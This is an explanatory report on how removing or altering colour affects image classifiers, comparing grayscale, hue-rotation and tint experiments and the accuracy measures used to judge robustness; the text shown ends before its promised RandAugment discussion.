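# How removing or changing colour affects image classifiers, and what RandAugment does about it

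## Colour shifts and how their effect on accuracy is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "bus" for a photograph or "tumour" for a tissue slide. It learns from pictures that people have labelled, most of them in colour. A colour shift is a change in the colours of new pictures relative to the training pictures, with the objects and their layout unchanged. It usually lowers accuracy, slightly for everyday objects and much more when the correct category depends on colour. Engineers try to prepare classifiers for such shifts by randomly altering the training pictures, for instance with RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen operations to each picture. The most common measure of how well this works can be misleading.

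### How a computer stores colour

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers between 0 and 255 that give the amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255), and any pixel with three equal values is a shade of grey. People usually describe a colour by its hue (such as red or green), its saturation (how vivid or washed out it is) and its brightness (how light or dark it is). Software can convert between the two descriptions. In the common HSV scheme (hue, saturation, value), hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest of the three numbers, divided by the largest. Brightness, called "value", is the largest number. The pale red (255, 128, 128) therefore has the same hue and brightness as pure red but about half its saturation.

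Grayscale conversion replaces the three numbers by one. The usual formula is

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

with unequal weights because the human eye is most sensitive to green and least sensitive to blue. PIL, a widely used imaging library for the programming language Python, applies exactly these weights. A classifier built for colour still expects three numbers per pixel, so the software copies Y into all three channels, an option that PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, includes in its grayscale function. The model then accepts the picture like any other; red, green and blue merely happen to agree everywhere.

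Grayscale conversion removes some colour contrasts and turns others into contrasts of light and dark. A pure red pixel, (255, 0, 0), has a grey value of 0.299 × 255 = 76.2, and a medium green one, (0, 130, 0), has a grey value of 0.587 × 130 = 76.3. Both round to 76, so both pixels become (76, 76, 76). If a ripe and an unripe tomato had these colours and were otherwise alike, nobody could tell them apart after the conversion. A brighter green, (0, 255, 0), has a grey value of 150 and remains visibly lighter than the red.

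The weights used to convert an image to grayscale determine which contrasts remain visible. Imatest, a maker of image-testing software, lists a second standard set of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. With those weights, the same stored values give 54 for the red pixel and 93 for the green one, an easily visible difference. Two laboratories that both report accuracy "on grayscale images" may therefore have used somewhat different images.

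In HSV, the red pixel has a brightness of 255 and the green one 130, although they have the same grayscale value. Rotating a picture's hue can therefore also change its grey values. For example, rotating pure red by 120° turns it into pure green and nearly doubles its grey value, from 76 to 150.

### Classifiers, augmentation and domains

The two families of classifier relevant here are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of one colour, and combines the responses over many layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and, at each layer, computes how much each patch should contribute to the description of every other patch. Training adjusts millions of internal weights in both kinds of model until their answers fit the training labels,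 but it doesn't specify whether they should use colour. If every bus in the training set is red, redness is as good a cue as a row of windows. The standard training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the model's top answer is right.

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of pictures while keeping their labels, so a mirrored picture of a bus is still labelled "bus". Colour jitter is a form of augmentation that randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and sometimes hue. *Divide and Contrast* (Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord, 2021) used a typical recipe, though for a method that learns without labels. It jittered the colours of a training picture with probability 0.8 and turned the picture grey with probability 0.2. These details matter when a model is tested on grey pictures,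 because such pictures are not new to a model trained on them throughout.

Colours also vary without any editing, because hospitals stain tissue differently and cameras render the same scene differently. A domain shift is a difference of this sort between the source of the training images and the source of the test images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with such shifts. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. Stain colour is an obvious difference between hospitals, but their patients can differ too. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that most patients at two of the three training hospitals had earlier-stage breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage. A model that fails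 at a new hospital may therefore be failing because of colour, the disease itself, or both.

There is good reason to treat artificial recolouring and real changes of image source separately. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to edited pictures often brought little or no robustness to unedited pictures from a new source.

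The phrase "colour-perspective shift" has no settled meaning, so this report uses it to mean a change in colour cues. A change of geometric viewpoint, such as photographing the bus from above, is a different shift, which the report covers only because RandAugment contains geometric operations as well as colour operations.

### Removing colour, training without it, and changing it

Three experiments go by similar names and answer different questions. Suppose that a classifier sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe.

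In test-time removal, the classifier trains on colour pictures and the experimenter converts only the test pictures to grey. The loss of accuracy shows how far this particular trained model relied on colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) uses the test this way, alongside similar tests that suppress shape or texture. The loss does not show that the task needs colour, because the tomato classifier might have managed with the sheen of the skin if training had given it a reason to. Some of the loss may also occur because grey pictures are unlike anything in the training set, rather than because information is missing. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression tests in general can disturb a model in ways that have little to do with the suppressed cue.

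The experimenter can instead remove colour from both the training and test pictures. The model can then learn to use other features, and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained and tested in colour shows how much colour adds to the task. Colour is essential for telling apart the two tomatoes above, which differ only in hue, but it probably adds little for most photographs of buses.

Burgert and colleagues include a dataset, ChestMNIST, in which every image is already grey. Converting these images to grayscale changes nothing, so the loss in accuracy is zero for any model. This result is not evidence that the model could cope with losing colour on other datasets.

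Recolouring replaces an image's colours with wrong ones, so a ripe tomato may become green. Burgert and colleagues do this by channel shuffle, which swaps the red, green and blue values among themselves. *The Shape of Events* (2026) instead rotates the hue of ImageNet pictures around the colour wheel in steps of 36° and records the accuracy of nine models at each angle, together with the drop from 0°. Unlike grayscale conversion, which only removes colour information, recolouring makes that information misleading, so a model that relies on colour can be confidently wrong. A model that passes one test will not necessarily pass the other. Training on some grey pictures could well teach a network to classify images without colour but leave it relying on colour whenever colour is present. *The Shape of Events* therefore reports its grayscale and hue results separately.

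### The measures

All of these experiments yield two accuracies, one on the original pictures and one on the altered pictures. The colour gap is the difference between them in percentage points:

colour gap = accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered images

Relative accuracy is their ratio:

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images ÷ accuracy on originals

A model that gets 80% of colour pictures right and 60% of the same pictures in grey has a colour gap of 20 percentage points and a relative accuracy of 0.75.

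The ratio understates the loss when there are few categories, because guessing already gives a high accuracy. If a model has to tell ripe fruit from unripe, with equal numbers of each, guessing is right half the time. A model that falls from 90% to 70% on this task has a relative accuracy of 0.78, although it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. To compare datasets with different numbers of categories, Burgert and colleagues rescale the result so that chance accuracy is 0 and the original accuracy is 1, which gives this model a score of 0.5.

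When images actually come from a different source, the corresponding measure is the domain gap, which is the score on new images from the training domains minus the score on images from an unseen domain. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from an unseen hospital, a domain gap of 22.9 points.

A domain gap is harder to interpret than a colour gap because it compares different pictures. A colour gap compares the same pictures before and after an edit, so the objects themselves are no harder in one set than in the other. Koh and colleagues give the example of a wheat-field dataset whose training images come from Europe and whose test images come from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to detect. If the test region is harder, a model would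 score lower there even if it had trained there, and the gap overstates the harm done by the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to mix some images from the test domain into the training set, score the resulting model on the test domain, and use that score as the point of comparison.

The Camelyon17 figure does not have this safeguard, so part of the 22.9-point gap could reflect harder slides. It is also noisy, as the two accuracies had standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points across repeated training runs. A method that appears to narrow the gap by two or three points may therefore have had no effect.

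### How a gap can mislead

The gap between a classifier's accuracy on original images and its accuracy on colour-shifted images can shrink because the second rises or because the first falls. The invented numbers below show one classifier before retraining and three possible results of retraining it with a new augmentation.

| Invented case | Accuracy in colour | Accuracy in grey | Colour gap | Relative accuracy |
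|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| Grey accuracy rose | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 0.88 |
| Colour accuracy fell | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.86 |
| Both fell | 65% | 58% | 7 points | 0.89 |

Only the retraining that raised accuracy on grey images was useful. The retraining that only lowered accuracy on colour images also halved the gap between the two. The classifier that became worse on both has the smallest gap and the highest relative accuracy of the four, so it would look best in a paper that reported only those two measures.

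The accuracy gap and relative accuracy can also rank models differently. Suppose model P scores 90% in colour and 72% in grey, while model Q scores 50% and 35%. Q has the smaller gap, at 15 points to P's 18, but P has the better relative accuracy because it keeps 80% of its original accuracy and Q keeps only 70%. The gap equals the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the relative accuracy, so a model with low original accuracy can't have a large gap, and one that guesses at random has no gap.

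Real models can also lose less accuracy than others when colour is removed, yet still be less accurate on grey images. Burgert and colleagues tested several networks on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, including two convolutional networks, the widely used ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. ResNet-50, after plain training, classified 95.4% of the originals correctly and had a relative accuracy of 0.924 in grey. EfficientNet classified 85.6% correctly and had a relative accuracy of 0.987. Multiplying these figures gives grey accuracies of 88.1% for ResNet-50 and 84.5% for EfficientNet, and so colour gaps of about 7 points and 1 point. EfficientNet is therefore much more robust by both relative accuracy and colour gap, but ResNet-50 is more accurate on the grey pictures. The comparison probably favours ResNet-50, since most of the photographs were ones that another ResNet-50 had classified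 with great confidence, but the conflict between the measures does not depend on that.

One measure is accuracy on the altered images alone, which Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe as the typical robustness score. A user who expects altered images can pick a model by this score, but it does not distinguish a model that the alteration barely affects from one that is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, although the second is still one percentage point more accurate after the shift.

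Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to 78 ordinary ImageNet models that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on standard ones. They call a model's distance above this trend its "effective robustness", and warn that it can rise even while both accuracies fall. On a test built from video frames, models with adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny alterations computed to fool the classifier, stood on average 6.7 points above the trend. Yet for ResNet-50 networks, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second score, the accuracy on shifted images with an intervention minus the accuracy without it. They call this "relative robustness", which is different from relative accuracy.

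The choice of measure can determine whether robustness appears to have improved or declined over time. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) damaged ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions, and compared how much each network's error rate rose. By that measure, robustness had declined between AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, and the far more accurate ResNet family. A later version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), points out that a classifier can lose less accuracy than another when pictures are damaged and still make more mistakes on them.

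From here on, this report gives both accuracies alongside any gap between them. Koh and colleagues ask people who develop methods on their datasets to do the same, so that readers can tell whether a model has become less affected by the shift or simply more accurate. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a more recent robustness benchmark, also lists both the average accuracy and the accuracy drop for every model it covers.

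## Removing colour: what a grayscale test shows

A trained classifier's colour reliance is the accuracy it loses when colour is removed from its test pictures. The simplest way to measure it is to convert the pictures to grayscale, which requires no retraining or new photographs. Most current networks lose a few percentage points on everyday objects, while people lose almost nothing. Networks lose far more on many medical and satellite images.

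### People and networks on the same photographs

Burgert and colleagues gave 20 volunteers and 12 networks the same test, using 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories such as dog, car and airplane. Each volunteer saw every photograph once, in one of five versions: unaltered, in grey, smoothed by a filter that removes fine texture but keeps edges, or cut into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid of tiles and shuffled. The version varied between volunteers, and since each saw only one, nobody could recognise a grey dog from having seen it in colour. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid breaks up an object's overall outline, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts.

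Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise that limits further processing in the brain. The volunteer then clicked on one of 16 category names or on "not clear". The networks received the same photographs in the same five conditions. Because the networks assign probabilities to ImageNet's 1,000 finer categories, the researchers added up the probabilities of all those that belong to the correct category, such as "dog", and counted the answer as correct only if the sum exceeded 0.5.

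In the table, the accuracy in grey is again the accuracy in colour multiplied by the relative accuracy.

| Observer | Type | Accuracy in colour | Accuracy in grey | Colour gap | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.1 points | 0.999 |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 85.6% | 84.5% | 1.1 points | 0.987 |
| CLIP ViT | transformer | 93.6% | 92.1% | 1.5 points | 0.984 |
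| ViT | transformer | 92.9% | 90.8% | 2.1 points | 0.977 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | convolutional | 94.0% | 91.1% | 2.9 points | 0.969 |
| DeiT | transformer | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 points | 0.969 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 93.4% | 89.8% | 3.6 points | 0.961 |
| EfficientNetV2 | convolutional | 93.2% | 89.2% | 4.0 points | 0.957 |
| Swin | transformer | 94.5% | 88.9% | 5.6 points | 0.941 |
| ResNet-50, plain training | convolutional | 95.4% | 88.1% | 7.3 points | 0.924 |
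| ConvMixer | convolutional | 87.4% | 77.9% | 9.5 points | 0.891 |
| MobileNetV3 | convolutional | 88.1% | 75.7% | 12.4 points | 0.859 |

The twelfth network, a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe, had a relative accuracy of 0.948.

The volunteers' score has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.005, so it is indistinguishable from no loss. The plain ResNet-50 scored 0.075 lower than the volunteers, with an interval of ±0.006. MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, lost the most, but size alone does not explain the losses. ViT, DeiT and Swin each have about 87 million weights, yet Swin lost more than twice as many points as ViT. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text, was the most accurate network on grey pictures.

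The 0.5 threshold exaggerates some of these losses. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 in colour and 0.45 in grey, with every other category below 0.3, its top answer is still "dog", but the grey image counts as an error. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the top answer instead, relative accuracy rose from 0.924 to 0.944 for the plain ResNet-50 and from 0.969 to 0.984 for ConvNeXtV2, removing about a quarter of the first network's loss and half of the second's. The top-answer rule seems the fairer basis for comparison, because the volunteers could also click on "dog" without being sure of it.

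For every network except ConvMixer, removing colour reduced accuracy less than any of the other three alterations. The plain ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy in grey, 83% with the outline broken up, 80% with the texture smoothed away, and 28% with the parts of the object shuffled. In a further experiment on everyday photographs, Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at a time. Accuracy fell least when only shape remained, and fell almost to zero when only colour remained.

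### Medical and satellite images

A second experiment by Burgert and colleagues compared datasets instead of networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of 15 datasets, using only random crops and mirror flips as augmentation, neither of which discourages the use of colour. Five of the datasets contain ordinary photographs, including collections of flowers and of cats and dogs. On these five, networks pretrained on ImageNet lost little accuracy when the test pictures were turned grey. Networks trained from scratch depended more on colour and texture. They were also much less accurate on the original colour pictures. On the flowers, they scored 51.9%, compared with 92.3% for the pretrained networks.

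The medical datasets behaved differently. Four of the five are in colour and show colon tissue, blood cells, skin lesions and retinas. The networks for these four were trained from scratch, and on most of them grayscale conversion caused what Burgert and colleagues call a substantial decline. They plot the declines without tabulating them, but they do list the accuracies in colour. These were 99.8% on colon tissue and 98.5% on blood cells but only 57.5% on retinas, where accuracy had less room to fall.

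On skin lesions, the network classified 79.1% of all pictures correctly, but its average accuracy across categories was only 54.4%, because it did much worse on the rarer ones. The overall drop in accuracy on grayscale images can therefore mask a different drop for rare conditions, which may matter most to a doctor.

Networks that sort satellite and aerial images into categories such as farmland and beach also performed notably worse when the images were grey, which surprised Burgert and colleagues. These networks relied on texture more than those in the other two fields did, but colour was a second important cue.

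### How far the loss measures reliance

Most of the photographs in the first experiment were easy for a ResNet-50, although Burgert and colleagues had to add some airplanes, knives and ovens by hand. If a network assigns a picture to "dog" with a probability of 0.99, removing a useful cue may not change the classification. The small losses on these photographs therefore probably understate the losses on ordinary ones.

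In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten ImageNet networks on 800 photographs, using the same sampling procedure as Burgert and colleagues. With colour removed, the networks kept between 87.6% and 99.1% of their accuracy. The five convolutional networks averaged 91.48% and the five transformers 96.05%. Burgert and colleagues found averages of about 94% and 97%, so the two studies agree on the rough size of the loss and that transformers lose less. The transformers also differ from the convolutional networks in their training data and augmentation, so their design may not be the reason.

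Results for individual networks differ between the studies. ViT kept 97.7% of its accuracy in the first study and 90.3% in the second, while Swin kept 94.1% and then 96.9%, so their order reversed. Testing a different trained copy of the same network, or using a different sample of photographs, can apparently shift the result by several points. A three-point difference in one such test is therefore not a good reason to choose one network over another.

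Jiang and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. The accuracy that a network loses depends both on how much it relies on a cue and on how much useful information the alteration destroys. Shuffling a picture into 36 tiles may simply do more damage than turning it grey. To put different alterations on one scale, Jiang and colleagues compute simple features of each picture, such as the strength of fine and coarse patterns in each colour channel, and measure how well these features separate the 16 categories. Separability, J, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

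damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) ÷ J(original pictures)

For example, if J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers can then compare two alterations at settings that cause equal damage.

When alterations were matched for damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from a distortion that disrupts shape. Burgert and colleagues had concluded the opposite from unmatched alterations. Jiang and colleagues did not extend the matching to colour, because they treated grayscale as a single fixed condition. Partial desaturation would have given them a range of strengths. The grayscale test still shows how much accuracy these networks lose without colour. But until somebody matches colour removal to the other alterations, the fact that it reduces accuracy less than shuffling or blurring should not be taken to mean that networks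 rely on colour less than on shape or texture.

Grayscale conversion appears to leave the other cues alone, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On four measures of texture and edges, Jiang and colleagues found that grey pictures scored between 0.994 and 0.996, where 1 means no change. Burgert and colleagues introduced the four measures for this purpose and define them on grayscale versions of the pictures. If Jiang and colleagues kept that definition, a score near 1 was almost guaranteed, because an edge between a red and a green of equal brightness would already be missing from the comparison.

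### From three networks to eighty-eight

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested how well three people and three networks that were well known at the time could sort images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Converting the images from colour to grayscale lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for AlexNet, 3.8 for VGG-16 and 2.9 for GoogLeNet, an average of 4.81. The people lost 1.88 points on average.

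The evidence for a difference between networks and people was weaker than these averages suggest. The individual volunteers lost 0.5, 1.3 and 3.9 points, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 7.7 for the last. All three network losses were statistically significant and none of the human losses was, but each network classified seven times as many pictures as each person. Geirhos and colleagues also drew the pictures from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on many of them in colour. That may have raised the networks' accuracy in colour and made their loss in grayscale look larger. The later experiment is much more convincing evidence of a human advantage because it used 20 volunteers and pictures from outside the training set.

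*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) later compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, one of which contrasted colour with grey. Networks were more accurate than people on a group of 12 sets that included this one, though people again had only 200 milliseconds per picture. On these 12 sets, the more accurate networks' mistakes overlapped with people's no more than the weaker networks' mistakes did, after correcting for chance agreement. A network can therefore match people's accuracy on grey pictures without recognising them in the same way.

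Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) needed grayscale images for a study of visual noise, so they first checked that removing colour did no great harm. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, they tested 88 networks on images in colour, in grayscale, and in grayscale at a fifth of the original contrast. They excluded 12 networks, including AlexNet, that classified fewer than half of the low-contrast grayscale images correctly. For the remaining 76, the change in accuracy was very small, partly because the exclusion had removed any network that grayscale and low contrast badly impaired.

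In all of these comparisons, part of the loss may come from the unfamiliarity of grey pictures rather than from the missing colour. ImageNet does contain some grey pictures, about 1% in the categories that the 2017 study used. CLIP's training pictures, which came from the web, probably included more of them, as Geirhos and colleagues point out in the 2021 study. This may partly explain CLIP's small loss. A test that changes only the test pictures cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of missing colour.

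### Reliance is not need

Training a second network on grayscale images from the start removes the effect of unfamiliar input and shows whether the task needs colour. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, ran this experiment on face matching, in which a network judges whether two photographs show the same person.

The researchers started with about four million face photographs from the web. Roughly 6% were already grey, and about a third of the people had at least one grey photograph. Learning to group a person's grey and colour photographs together might by itself teach a network to ignore colour, so the researchers removed the grey ones. They trained networks of three depths on the remaining 3.9 million photographs, once in colour and once after conversion to grey. The table shows the average accuracy on five standard test sets for one of the two training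 methods.

| Network | Trained and tested in colour | Trained in grey, tested in colour | Trained and tested in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38% | 96.13% | 96.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28% | 97.19% | 97.34% |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45% | 97.48% | 97.44% |

ResNet-18, the shallowest network, did slightly but consistently worse without colour. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that it has too little capacity to learn the more intricate features that could replace colour. For ResNet-101, the differences were no larger than those between repeated training runs. The second training method gave similar results.

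Colour-trained face networks hardly rely on colour either. When Bhatta and colleagues converted test photographs to grey, the similarity scores that a strong colour-trained network gave to pairs of faces stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97 between the colour and grey versions. They also trained a ResNet-50 in colour with one filter in its first layer instead of the usual 64, so the later layers received only that filter's output. Training made the filter very close to the standard grayscale formula, and average accuracy was 97.25%, almost the same as with 64 filters.

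The reason is that lighting and cameras change the apparent colour of a face so much that colour carries little information about identity. Bhatta and colleagues averaged the skin colour in ten photographs of each of 200 people, then checked whether the photograph with the most similar skin colour showed the same person. This worked better than chance with few people in the pool, but came close to guessing as they added more. They limit their conclusion to face matching from uncontrolled photographs, and accept that colour matters for some other tasks. Colour might be more useful even for faces if every photograph had the same lighting and background.

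Burgert and colleagues did not train networks on grey versions of their medical and satellite datasets, so the large drops in performance show that the networks relied on colour, but not that they needed it. When a network had trained on ImageNet before it trained on satellite images, suppressing colour or texture did less damage, in some cases by as much as 20%. The images and categories were the same, which suggests that at least part of the original reliance was avoidable. The effects of ImageNet training were more mixed on medical images. An experiment like the one on faces would show how much accuracy is lost when networks have no colour to learn from.

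### Which categories suffer most

Averages over a dataset can hide categories that depend heavily on colour. Burgert and colleagues calculated relative accuracy separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using a ResNet-50 that was 74.2% accurate on colour images. Shuffling the parts of the object did more harm than removing colour in 94.2% of the categories, and smoothing away texture did more harm in 77.6%. In the other 22.4%, removing colour did at least as much harm as smoothing away texture.

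The examples that Burgert and colleagues give of the worst-affected categories are sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot, chain and tam-tam (a kind of gong), and they include nothing with as distinctive a colour as a lemon or a flamingo. Several of these objects are usually made of metal, and the yellow of brass or bronze may help to identify them, but a tank suit can be any colour. A likelier explanation for some of the list is that ImageNet contains near-duplicate categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". A network has little basis for choosing between two such labels, so almost any change to the picture can change its choice. Each category also has only 50 validation pictures. If a network gets 20 of them right in colour, one extra mistake in grey lowers its relative accuracy by 0.05.

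The stronger pattern is that losing colour matters more for classifying land seen from above than for recognising objects. Buses come in many colours, but they have wheels, windows and a characteristic outline, so a network still has useful cues without colour. Patches of land often have no characteristic outline. Water, grass and bare soil differ in colour and texture, so a smooth green field may resemble a smooth brown one once both are grey.

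Medical laboratories often dye tissue and blood because the structures of interest would otherwise be hard to tell apart. In two kinds of white blood cell, eosinophils and basophils, the dyes turn the granules orange-red and dark blue-purple respectively. Grayscale conversion removes this difference in hue, but the purple granules still come out darker than the orange ones, so a network can partly distinguish them by brightness. Where two dyes are equally bright, it has to rely on the size and shape of the stained structures.

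## Changing colour: wrong hues, colour casts and misleading colours

A wrong colour can hurt a classifier more than a missing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ripe tomato's sheen and outline favour "ripe" over "unripe" by 3 to 1, and its red colour favours "ripe" by 9 to 1. If the two cues are independent, the combined odds are 27 to 1 for "ripe". In grey, only the 3 to 1 from sheen and outline remains, so the classifier is less certain but still right. If the tomato is recoloured green, and green favours "unripe" by 9 to 1, the combined odds become 3 to 1 for "unripe", and the classifier gets it wrong.

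By this argument, a wrong colour should do more harm than a missing one wherever colour is a strong cue. Tests on real networks only partly support this. A strong tint over the whole picture does a lot of harm, but wrong hues often do only about as much harm as removing colour.

### Ways of making a colour wrong

Hue rotation adds the same angle to the hue of every pixel. White, grey and black pixels don't change because they have no hue.

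A saturation change multiplies the saturation of every pixel by some factor. This weakens or exaggerates the evidence from colour, but it doesn't turn red into green. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses random hue shifts of up to half a turn around the colour wheel in either direction, and random saturation factors from 0.1 (almost grey) to 1.9 (very vivid).

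Channel shuffling can swap red and blue, which turns the orange (255, 128, 0) into the blue (0, 128, 255) but leaves pure green unchanged. Moving all three values along by one place rotates the hue by 120°. Burgert and colleagues describe the shuffle as leaving intensity unaltered. This is true if intensity means the plain average of the three values, but the shuffle can change the usual grey value, which is 76 for pure red and 29 for pure blue.

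A colour cast is a tint over the whole picture. A common cause is wrong white balance, the camera's correction for the colour of the light. Household bulbs give orange light, for example, so the camera strengthens blue relative to red until white paper comes out white. With the wrong setting, the tint remains or a new one appears. If red comes out 20% too strong and blue 20% too weak, the mid-grey (128, 128, 128) becomes (154, 128, 102), a dull brown. Unlike a hue rotation, a cast tints whites and greys and shifts every colour in the same direction.

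### How often predictions change

In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues rotated the hue of ImageNet pictures in steps of 10° and tested five convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016. They measured both accuracy and prediction stability, which is how often a network gave a picture the same label as before the rotation, whether or not that label was right. A network that replaces one wrong label with another is less stable but no less accurate.

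Averaged over all angles of hue rotation, relative performance fell by 41.5% for AlexNet, 22.9% for VGG16, 21.4% for ResNet-18, 14.3% for DenseNet-161 and 11.3% for ResNet-50. The largest drops came within the first 30°, which is enough to turn red into orange. Beyond about 80°, further rotation made little difference, perhaps because a colour that is already wrong for an object can't become much more wrong. Saturation changes lowered performance by only 4.0% on average, as expected, since they leave the hues unchanged.

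Mertens and colleagues note on a poster about the work that the new labels were not just the network's second choice moving into first place. Predictions also changed more often on pictures that the network had originally misclassified, so a count of changed predictions overstates the loss of correct ones.

A network's sensitivity to colour must depend on the colours in its training pictures as well as on its architecture. In their last experiment, Mertens and colleagues retrained three of the networks with random hue and saturation changes. Stability under hue shifts improved by 19% for AlexNet, 13% for VGG16 and 12% for ResNet-18, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The architectures were the same, so these improvements are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that sensitivity to colour is a property of the architecture and not of the training data. Mertens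 and colleagues reached that conclusion after repeating the test on networks trained with other pictures, including photographs of places.

### Wrong hues and grey on the same networks

Two studies each tested both grey and wrong hues on the same networks and photographs. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), De and Pedersen used 49,101 ImageNet pictures. They set every pixel's hue to 0°, which turned all colours into shades of red, and made a grey version by setting saturation to zero. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025), Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets applied twelve alterations one at a time, including grayscale and random hue changes.

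| Study and wrong hue | Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy in grey | Accuracy with wrong hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and Pedersen, all hues red | AlexNet | 56.7% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| | GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| | VGG-19 | 72.4% | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| | DenseNet | 77.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| | ResNet | 78.3% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| Kharyuk and colleagues, random hues | AlexNet | 56.3% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
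| | VGG-11 | 68.9% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 55.9% | 55.3% |

In all three networks that Kharyuk and colleagues tested, hue change and grayscale did the most harm of the twelve alterations, more than blurring the picture, rotating it or blanking out a rectangle. Random saturation changes did much less harm, with losses of between 4 and 9 points. Hue change was slightly worse than grayscale, and the true difference may be larger, because the random hue changes probably include some small shifts, whereas grayscale always removes all the colour. The study is recent, but all three network designs date from 2015 or earlier.

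In De and Pedersen's test, most networks in the table did at least as well on pictures with wrong hues as on grey ones. Only DenseNet did worse, by 0.4 points, and GoogLeNet did much better on the red pictures than on the grey ones. The way the grey pictures were made may explain part of this. Setting saturation to zero in HSV changes all three of a pixel's colour values to the largest of them, so a pure red tomato and the white plate beneath it both become (255, 255, 255), and the outline of the tomato disappears. The usual grayscale formula would have given the tomato a value of 76 and the plate 255. The reddened version keeps the outline, because the tomato stays red and the plate stays white.

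Recolouring can have an advantage over any grayscale conversion because it preserves many boundaries between vivid and dull areas, which can make up for some of the harm from the false colours. The false colours still cause errors. De and Pedersen report that the networks tended to assign the reddened pictures to categories such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine.

The grey columns also support the suspicion that the 800 easy photographs in the previous section understate how much accuracy classifiers lose without colour. A plain ResNet-50 lost 7.3 points when sorting those photographs into 16 broad categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-18 lost 13.8 points, and even the much stronger EfficientNet-B7 lost 5.1.

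Burgert and colleagues tested channel shuffling on the same everyday, medical and satellite datasets as grayscale, with broadly similar results. The one notable exception was skin lesions, where shuffling reduced accuracy more than grayscale did. This is consistent with the tomato argument, since colour is a strong cue for that task, but the other medical datasets that depended on colour did not show the same pattern. Shuffling may also be a weaker test than it appears, because about a sixth of the pictures keep their true colours if the random orders include the original one.

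### Tints over the whole picture

De and Pedersen caused much larger drops in accuracy by setting one or two of the three colour channels to zero. With only the blue channel left, ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 18.6% and AlexNet's from 56.7% to 0.9%. The networks classified most of the blue pictures as underwater categories, such as jellyfish, or as night scenes, so they were associating blue with water or darkness rather than guessing at random.

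However, keeping only the blue channel removes much more than the correct colours. Pure red and pure green both turn black, and white turns dark blue, with a grey value of 29. Copying the blue channel into all three channels would have given a grey picture with the same detail and no tint. Comparing classifiers' results on the two versions would have isolated the effect of the tint.

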